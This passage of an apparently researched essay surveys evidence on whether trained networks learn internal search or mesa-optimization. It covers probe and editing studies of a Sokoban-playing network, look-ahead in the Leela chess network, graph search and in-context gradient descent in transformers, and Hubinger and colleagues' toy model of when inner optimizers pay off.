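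The most suggestive result came from giving the network more time. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although it had received no new information. The network with the flat memory did not improve with the extra steps.

A planner would behave like this, but so might a large collection of learned heuristics that take several rounds to settle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore count a network as planning only if it forms plans internally, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

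### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and used linear probes to read its channels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies some of a network's internal numbers by weights and adds them up to make a prediction. If such a simple calculation can predict something, the network has probably already computed it.

They trained the probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The basic probe was given only the 32 numbers for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

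Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, using all three layers at once. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reaches 100% only if a probe finds every real case and has no false positives. The probe for box pushes scored 86.4% and the one for the player's steps 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and watched plans form. Several chains of arrows grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first planned a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked, or changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation this gave the network.

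A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the goal, where the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

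| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Same, random edit | Box takes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues had designed these simple levels for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in 49.3% of cases. Edits that would have stranded the box often failed. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits to the player's own path worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any direction counted. Once the edits stopped, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

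### Walking in circles to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training reinforced it because the extra steps give the network time to improve its plan before it makes an irreversible move.

Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the box probe scored 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels, so the plan was worse than usual. The score then rose by about 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Holding the player still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had after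 the circle for 30 steps or more.

They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent standing or circling stayed about the same. Some of the remaining circles may be accidents.

Pacing probably also explains why Guez and colleagues found that extra time helped. The network solved some levels only when given six extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

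### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many stand for a direction. If the number for a square is high in a "box right" channel, the network will push a box right from that square. They counted 59 of these "path channels", including some that combine several directions.

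The weights between these channels show how a plan grows. In outline, the network does this:

```
mark a first step beside every box and every target
repeat:
    extend each path by one square, going straight on if possible
    where a path hits an obstacle, erase it from that end backwards
    where two directions compete for a square,
        strengthen the stronger one and weaken the other
```

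The network does all of this everywhere on the board at once. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path generally turns only when something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers, and the weights that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it. Other channels turn the box routes into a route for the player and pick the next step.

In one test level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes appeared with almost equal strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed.

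In another level, a path growing back from the target went straight past a turning and ended at a wall. The negative numbers erased the dead end, and the path then grew from the turning instead. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels. The edit prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in channels that hold long-term plans, but only 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative numbers also have other uses.

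Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension weights. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

The account is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

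In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents had no internet access and weren't told what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, they recovered 75.8% of the earlier paper's findings. They did best on the findings from probes, but they missed that the network plans from both ends. The result provides only limited independent confirmation, because Chung also worked on the earlier paper and the agents' language models may have seen it in training.

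### What the researchers supplied

Guez and colleagues stress that they used only standard parts, but those parts suit Sokoban very well. A push moves a box by one square, and each layer can pass information to a neighboring square. The channels have the same layout as the board, so the network didn't have to develop its own map, and neither did Andre's gold-collecting agents. The researchers also supplied the loop that reruns the layers and a memory that can carry a plan from one move to the next.

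Their comparisons suggest how much each part matters. Without the grid, success fell to 74%. Repetition within a move seems less important, because nine different layers that each ran once did about as well in the end as three layers that ran three times. On medium-difficulty levels, the nine layers did slightly better, with 94% against 91.5%. A network without memory can also hold a plan that a probe can read, but it must recompute the plan at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues' version of such a network solved 59.4% of medium levels, while the repeated-layer network solved 76.6%.

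The large set of training levels also helped. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse than those trained on the large set, even on those 1,000 levels. Guez and colleagues think the large set works better because it includes easier levels that prepare the network for harder ones. In the terms used for evolved programs, the easy levels and the points for each box made a planner more reachable.

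Gradient descent had to find the rest, including how to store directions in channels, extend paths from both ends, erase dead ends and let routes compete. But in the chess mate solvers, a supplied primitive tried all the moves and picked the best. Compared with any of the evolved programs, the Sokoban network is therefore better evidence that training can produce a process that weighs alternatives, even when the task is only to solve puzzles.

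### Whether the network compares plans by value

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning that it does not compare several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The number of extra steps the network needed to solve a level was also only weakly related to how much work A* needed.

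After working out the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues changed their view and concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the numbers in the path channels resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each move is. Targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them, and the competition between directions keeps the highest. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk on the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network "a mesa-optimizer model organism", a simple example for other researchers to study.

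But the numbers don't measure the length of a route, although the reward penalizes every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they filled in all but two squares of each route in the network's memory, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

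This test shows how the network ends up choosing short routes, but it isn't a strong argument against calling the process search. Breadth-first search doesn't compare route lengths either. It extends all routes at the same rate and stops when one arrives, so filling in part of its work in advance could cause the same error. The network is less reliable than breadth-first search, since it is biased toward straight lines and may suppress a route before finishing it.

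The network does compare candidates when it runs, but the ones that Taufeeque and colleagues have traced are pieces of routes that conflict at a particular square. Finding a route for one box is easy compared with arranging several boxes so that none blocks another, and how the network does the harder task is mostly unexplained. It sometimes does it badly, and in one simple level it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Nobody has yet shown that the network scores complete plans for all four boxes and picks the best. If it did, it would be a much clearer case of the optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

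### Larger levels and other goals

The network's layers can run on a board of any size, but the part that turns their output into a move accepts only 10 by 10 grids. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe and tested the network on levels designed by people. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original size and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. One of the larger levels took 128 extra steps, so the network can sometimes use more computation on a harder problem.

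However, the network solved a simple zigzag corridor only on grids up to 15 by 15, no matter how much time it had. The numbers in the path channels fade with distance, and training on small boards had never required them to reach further. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the channels by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and one winding level of 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for that winding level got stuck in a loop. The network has learned a procedure that works on levels well beyond those it trained on, but unlike the evolved binary search or the Hanoi solver, it doesn't work at every size.

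The network takes the target positions from the board, so moving a target gives it a new goal. This is a limited form of Wentworth's retargeting, similar to that of BFGP's corridor program, though the Sokoban network has to work out a route. The goal must still be to put boxes on targets. Guez and colleagues used the same design for other games, including a version of Pac-Man, but trained a new network for each.

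*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the Sokoban network, calls it a mesa-optimizer but adds that it may not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever scores best by its own goals. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a simpler network from the start of the same research. It calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but says its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable optimizers.

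## Look-ahead and optimization inside transformers

The Sokoban network could gain time by walking in circles, because its memory carried the plan from one move to the next. A transformer can't delay its answer this way. It splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A fixed number of layers update these numbers in turn, and the last layer's numbers determine the output. Each layer includes an operation called attention, which can pass information between tokens.

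A transformer with six layers runs all six to produce each token, whether the problem is easy or hard. If it searches, it must either fit the search into one pass through those layers or spread it over many tokens by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back.

### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine uses a handwritten tree search, but they examined only the network that suggests moves. This network is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each square of the board. It has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses every move in a single forward pass.

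They wanted positions that are hard to solve by general appearance, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and those that Leela itself got wrong, since it might not represent the correct line at all. That left about 22,500.

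In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it picks the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the original solution was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions. Then they reran it on the original position, but replaced the numbers it had computed for one square in one layer with those from the altered version.

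Replacing the layer 10 numbers on the square of the third move cut the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

They also traced how this information travels. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

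The selection probably favored look-ahead in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. Such replies occur in 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker where the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

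### Comparing lines, and ignoring the result

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though these signs were weaker for moves further ahead. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it weighs where each move leads. This is the best evidence so far that the chess network compares candidate moves, but Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

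In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler features. For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. Only about 7% of the features in the two sets appeared in both, which they interpret as parallel reasoning about the two moves. I find this less convincing than Cruz's result, because Leela calculates a move's score from the numbers on the squares where the move starts and ends, so simple heuristics for two different moves would also use mostly separate features.

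Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted layer 13 to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

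Leela can also estimate who is winning in a position. In 97% of these puzzles, its estimate was more favorable after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that generated both positions and compared the estimates would have chosen correctly in those cases. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to be one of several influences on its move, and a general preference for safe play can outweigh it.

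Leela also had more help than the Sokoban network. It learned from games that an earlier network played with the handwritten tree search, and it was trained to imitate that search by predicting the share of visits the search gave to each move. Its input also included, for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The training data did not include the steps of the search, so gradient descent still had to find a way to look ahead.

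### Searching a graph in one pass

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers only on search problems. The input lists the connections in a graph, which are one-way and never lead back to an earlier point, and names a start and a goal. The network has to give the next point on a route to the goal. They measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps one has to follow from the start to tell which first step leads to the goal.

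Researchers trained six-layer networks on 883 million examples, using graphs of up to 41 points. A network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly even on problems with a lookahead of five, because nearly all its training problems had a lookahead of one or two. Another network was trained on equal numbers of problems at every lookahead up to 20, with graphs designed so that shortcuts wouldn't work. It was almost perfect on all the types of graph tested.

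By tracing the important attention operations, Saparov and colleagues found that this network does roughly the following:

```
for every point, note which points are one step away
in each layer, for every point at once:
    choose a point at the edge of its reachable set
    add everything that can be reached from there
```

On a chain of points, each merge doubles the known distance, so three merges extend it from one step to eight. Breadth-first search would need eight rounds. The right first step is then any neighbor of the start from which the goal can be reached. In practice, the networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. One network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but failed beyond that.

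The algorithm fits easily into a small network, but networks learn it less often in training as the graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, each on 236 million examples, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. With graph size fixed at 31 points, larger networks did not reliably need less training.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, studied training without a mixture of easy and hard problems. Each graph was a star, with several chains of equal length leading out from the start and the goal at the end of one of them. They trained each model on a single chain length and scored only its choice of chain. A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of chains.

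| Model | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training | 5 |
| Best further-trained models, tested beyond their training depth | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, given only examples in its prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the greatest tested |

Models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, although models trained at five could sometimes handle those depths. The main difficulty was therefore discovering the method. A network that can follow only three steps gets no credit on a problem that needs six, just as an evolved recursive program gets none if it lacks its base case. In Saparov and colleagues' mixture, the easy problems rewarded those first few steps.

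A star graph may not require much search, though. It has no forks when traced backward from the goal, so a model can follow a single chain to the start without considering the other branches. The attention patterns in Xu and colleagues' small transformer suggest that it did this. Their results measure how many steps a model can take in sequence in one pass, and are weaker evidence of how many alternatives it can compare.

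### Learning from examples in one pass

The learning rules that AutoML-Zero evolved changed a model's weights in a separate `Learn` step. A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2016, Wang and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) and Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks, so that the networks could learn a new task through changes in their memory alone. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), these networks did almost as well on simple tasks as algorithms known to be optimal in the long run.

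For transformers, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs of numbers, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and the model to fit is *y* = *wx*. The average squared error, halved for convenience, is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *w* by

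Δ*w* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

If *w* starts at 0, its new value is (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*)

An attention layer can calculate the formula above. It measures how well the new token matches each earlier one, multiplies each match by a value taken from that earlier token, and adds up the results. The output equals the formula if the match is *x*ᵢ*x*, the value is *y*ᵢ, and the layer scales the total by η/*N*. When each example has several inputs, *x*ᵢ*x* becomes a dot product and the rest stays the same.

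For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit *w* = 2. If η/*N* is 0.1, one gradient step gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, which predicts 3 for a new input of 3. In the attention layer, the matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying them by 2 and 4 and adding the results gives 6 + 24 = 30, which scales by 0.1 to the same prediction, 3. The layer also subtracts the current predictions from the two known answers, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. This raises the prediction to 4.5, as a second gradient step would, and further layers would bring it closer to the correct answer, 6.

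This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a one-layer network on random regression tasks, typically with ten examples of ten inputs each. Its predictions almost matched those of one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched those they had worked out by hand. Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent, but closely matched a version that also transforms the inputs at each step.

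Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers. The networks do reduce an error defined by the examples in the prompt, but like the evolved learning rules, they calculate each improvement directly, without comparing alternatives. They were also explicitly trained to learn from examples, because every input was a set of examples followed by a question. The clearest results used a simplified form of attention that omits the usual step of converting match scores into weights that add up to 1.

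### Whether language models learn this way

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to ordinary prediction of the next token, and proposes that this training also installs a gradient-based optimizer. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that this describes real language models. They raise several objections:

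- Language models train on ordinary text, which isn't a long series of regression problems.
- In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, the hand-built solution would make over 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices zero. The real matrices contain far fewer values near zero.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas the order of the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably.

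Shen and colleagues also compared the two processes directly in LLaMa-7B, and found that giving it examples in the prompt changed its predictions differently from training it on the same examples. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. The point about order rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every other method of learning from a prompt.

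Even for regression, trained transformers may use a faster method than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they do, and that this method also takes account of how the gradient changes.

A language model may instead use the examples in a prompt mostly to select among skills it already has. *Learning without training* (2025) cites an experiment in which replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones hurt performance only slightly. A model fitting itself to the examples should have done much worse. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes two mechanisms in real language models, neither of which needs to optimize anything. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, while others carry a compact representation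 of the task.

### Search written out in text

When a model writes down its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The text can then record what the model has tried, and the model can work longer on harder problems.

Reinforcement learning encourages this without rewarding search directly. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more likely. Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers with a sum of 13 and a product of 40. If the model tries 4 and 9 first, it reaches the right answer only if it checks the product, finds that it is 36, and goes back to try 5 and 8. Over many problems, training therefore strengthens the habits of proposing, checking and backtracking. These habits were already present in the model's training text, which included people's written reasoning with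 its many corrections and second attempts.

The resulting search may not be systematic. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) finds that reasoning models overlook important candidates, invent invalid ones and explore the same ones repeatedly. It argues that this wandering works on small problems, but that its success rate falls exponentially as problems grow. For example, a model that overlooks the right option 10% of the time would get through 5 choices in a row 59% of the time, but 20 choices only 12% of the time.

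*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines the solutions that several early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, gave to a mathematics problem. In one example, the model solved the problem and then wrote out a new solution. When an attempt failed, it tended to start again with a different approach, whereas a tree search would have gone back to an earlier step and branched from there. The models in both papers are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

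Small transformers can carry out a systematic search in text if they are trained on examples of one. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models that reached a depth of 20 had trained on written examples of backtracking and needed only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the steps of depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, then goes back to the last point with an untried branch. The networks learned these steps at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't learn them with less computation.

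Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer needs only two layers to do depth-first search if it writes each point it visits as a token. They also proved that an idealized form of gradient descent finds such a network, given suitable examples of the search, and that the trained network works on new graphs. With more layers, a network can look further ahead before each choice. A network with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. This last result does not show that training will find such a network.

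In all three cases, the researchers gave the transformer a search to imitate. The results show that transformers can learn to execute a written search, but not that reinforcement learning would discover one from scratch.

The AI agents of late 2026 plan and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their behavior alone doesn't show which process is responsible. An agent that repairs a large program might recall a similar repair, follow good heuristics, look ahead within each forward pass, or compare alternatives in its written notes. The software around the model runs tests and returns error messages, so some of the checking happens outside the network. Comparing a model's performance with and without written reasoning, as Xu and colleagues did, can at least show how much the model depends on that reasoning.

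### How the two routes compare

The first three rows of this table describe computation within one pass, and the last describes search across many tokens:

| Case | What people supplied | Compares candidates when it runs | Takes more steps on harder problems | Accepts other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network | Results of a tree search to imitate, one token per square | Probably, in some positions | No, always 15 layers | No |
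| Graph-search network | Balanced mixture of problems without shortcuts | Yes, tracks where each point leads | No | Any goal in the graph |
| Regression network | Training only on sets of examples | No, calculates each improvement | No | Any examples of the same form |
| Written reasoning | Human text, problems with checkable answers | Often, but not always systematically | Yes, by writing more | Almost any goal that can be put into words |

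Written reasoning comes closest to Wentworth's general-purpose search, because the same model can be given a proof, a broken program or a travel plan to work on. It is also the only one of the four that can work longer on a given problem, so it is the only candidate for a general procedure in the sense used for the evolved programs. The graph-search network has the clearest search algorithm within a single forward pass, but it learned that algorithm from a task that consisted entirely of searching.

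## What the cases share, and whether they carry over to gradient descent

On the four questions used to tell search from heuristics, the main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Main parts supplied | Compares candidates when it runs | Effort grows with the instance | Accepts other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's tree search | Self-calls, moves to child nodes | Yes, tests each leaf | Yes | No |
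| Andre's map-making agents | Memory laid out like the world, repeat operations | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Chess mate solvers | Loops over moves, best-move rule | Yes | Only to a fixed depth | No |
| Cazenave's Go formulas | The whole tree search | No, the supplied search does | Only through the supplied search | No |
| Evolved binary search | Loop, markers for both ends | Only a few positions | Yes | Any key |
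| BFGP's planning programs | Pointers, conditional jumps | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| OOPS's Hanoi solver | Recursion template | No | Yes | Only another peg |
| DreamCoder's *fold* | Recursion operator | No | Yes | Any combining function |
| AutoML-Zero's learning rules | Training loop, call to `Learn` | No, calculates each step | Through the supplied loop | Any task of the same form |
| AlphaEvolve's search-mode programs | Language model, evaluator, request for a search | Yes | Usually not | No |
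| Sokoban network | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | Yes, at least pieces of routes | Up to a point | Other target positions |
| Chess network | Results of a tree search to imitate | Probably, in some positions | No | No |
| Graph-search network | Balanced mixture of search problems | Yes | No | Any goal in the graph |
| Written reasoning | Human text, checkable answers | Often | Yes | Almost any |

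Among the programs, Brave's tree searches, the mate solvers and AlphaEvolve's search-mode programs clearly compare candidates. But Brave's task was itself a search, the mate solvers had a primitive that tries every move, and AlphaEvolve was prompted to write a search. A language model once put a breadth-first search into a planning heuristic without being asked, but it had presumably seen many such searches in training. The Sokoban network is still the best example of a system that weighs alternatives without having been shown how or asked to.

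### What decided between search and heuristics

What program search found depended mostly on the primitives. When they already included a comparison of moves, evolution found programs that compare moves. When a fixed skeleton made the comparison, as in the Go experiments, evolution found heuristics for the skeleton to use. With simpler primitives, program search mostly found short procedures that compute the answer directly.

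A loop or recursion operator supplied by the researchers explains most of the "yes" answers about effort in the upper half of the table. Every evolved or enumerated program that handles instances of any size repeats steps using an operation the researchers provided. But a loop doesn't make a program compare anything. The list-reversing program and the Hanoi solver only repeat a fixed rule, although this doesn't make their loops less general.

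Varied training instances pushed programs toward generality. Wolfson and Sipper generated new random arrays in every generation for this reason. After they removed the midpoint primitive, they also had to lengthen the training arrays to between 200 and 300 numbers, since shorter ones tended to produce programs that failed on other lengths. Variety led to search in the Sokoban and graph-search networks, where no short rule is known that gives the right move in every instance, but variety alone was not enough to produce it.

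The effect of limiting or penalizing run time depended on what the task required. Hauptman and Sipper rewarded mate solvers for examining few positions. They note that a program might have solved the problems by applying the supplied mate-in-one test at every depth, but evolution did not produce this solution. The reward eliminated exhaustive search but not selective search, because a program that didn't look ahead would have missed most of the long mates. In the lookup experiments, the limit on rounds ruled out checking every position, and evolution produced a method that hardly searches. The Sokoban network's pacing suggests that extra planning was worth more than the penalty for each step.

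### A model of when inner search pays

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why varied tasks might favor a learned optimizer. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one program out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total and the task has *N* different situations. The learned program can do *x* bits of optimization itself in each situation, but training must first spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a program that can do this. It divides the rest among the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

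(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training finds the *x* that makes this as large as possible. Bits spent on tuning are shared among all the situations, while a bit of inner optimization is available in full in each one.

For example, let *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*². The best *x* is where the marginal number of bits needed for more inner optimization, 20*x*, equals *N*, so *x* = *N*/20. It can't exceed 10, because *f*(10) already uses all 1,000 bits.

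| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits per situation | Bits with no inner optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 500.05 | 500 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, training can tune a separate policy for each, so inner optimization adds almost nothing. It accounts for a quarter of the total optimization with 100 situations and all of it with 1,000.

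These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Bits from training and bits from inner optimization must be interchangeable, every situation must need a completely different policy, *f*(*x*) must not depend on the number of situations, and the computer must be fast enough to run the inner optimization. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy and say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

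Readers questioned two of the argument's assumptions in comments on its blog version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. One said that the cost of an optimizer depends heavily on the environment, because an efficient optimizer has to include knowledge about its problems. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections are one-way and never form a loop. One author agreed that the cost varies, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer. Another reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text, which violates the assumption of separate policies.

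The program-search cases show how much that last assumption matters. BFGP's list-reversing program works on infinitely many lists, but one policy covers them all, so *N* is 1 in the model's sense, and training on more lists doesn't make inner optimization more useful. AutoML-Zero's tasks fit the model better, since each one needed different weights, and evolution produced a learning procedure only when there were many tasks. That procedure optimizes at run time, as the model predicts, but it does so by calculating each step rather than comparing candidates, a distinction the model doesn't include.

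Varied situations are not enough for search to generalize well. A third reader noted that the program must also know which options it has, what they would lead to and how good the results would be. The mate solvers got the first two kinds of knowledge from primitives that made and undid legal moves. The Sokoban network had to learn how moves change the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues found part of that knowledge in the weights that extend its paths. BFGP's programs could not find out what an action would do without taking it.

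### Whether training favors short programs

The compression argument doesn't need many different situations. A good policy may be very complicated if it lists what to do in every case. A program that searches for the right action can be much shorter, because it stores only the search method and the criterion for success. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training is biased toward simple solutions, it will tend to select the search program. They expect the effect to be strongest in tasks like chess, which has a huge number of positions but one strategy that works in all of them. A network that classifies random noise would gain nothing from search, because noise has no structure to exploit.

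People still use the compression argument. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, lists compression among the pressures that make learned optimizers likely. It adds that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters as environments become more varied.

The argument that a preference for short programs favors search compares search only with a stored list of answers. OOPS's Hanoi solver uses ten instructions to produce more than a billion moves for 30 disks, and it never compares two moves. The evolved sorting program is similarly short. These cases support the claim that a preference for short programs works against stored answers, but they don't show that it favors search over other short procedures.

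Vendrov raises another objection to the argument. Search programs are often the shortest when computing time is unlimited. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. For ten items that takes 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas the evolved sort makes 100 comparisons. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than a computer's. In gradient descent, by contrast, the network's size fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training adjusts the weights to make the best use of it.

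Suppose a network can do 5 billion operations before it answers. It could use 1 billion to evaluate each of five candidate moves, or all 5 billion on one more refined judgment of the position. Search is worthwhile only if comparing the five rough judgments gives a better move. Vendrov thinks that it often won't, and that any bias gradient descent has toward short programs is too weak to make up for this disadvantage.

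He allows several exceptions. His argument covers only processes that compare candidates, so training could still produce a controller that represents a goal and steers toward it. In domains with few regularities, such as random mazes, search may work best because there may be no good shortcut. A training method that required a short description to specify the whole network could also favor short programs. Brains evolved under this constraint, since the genome that specifies them is much smaller than they are.

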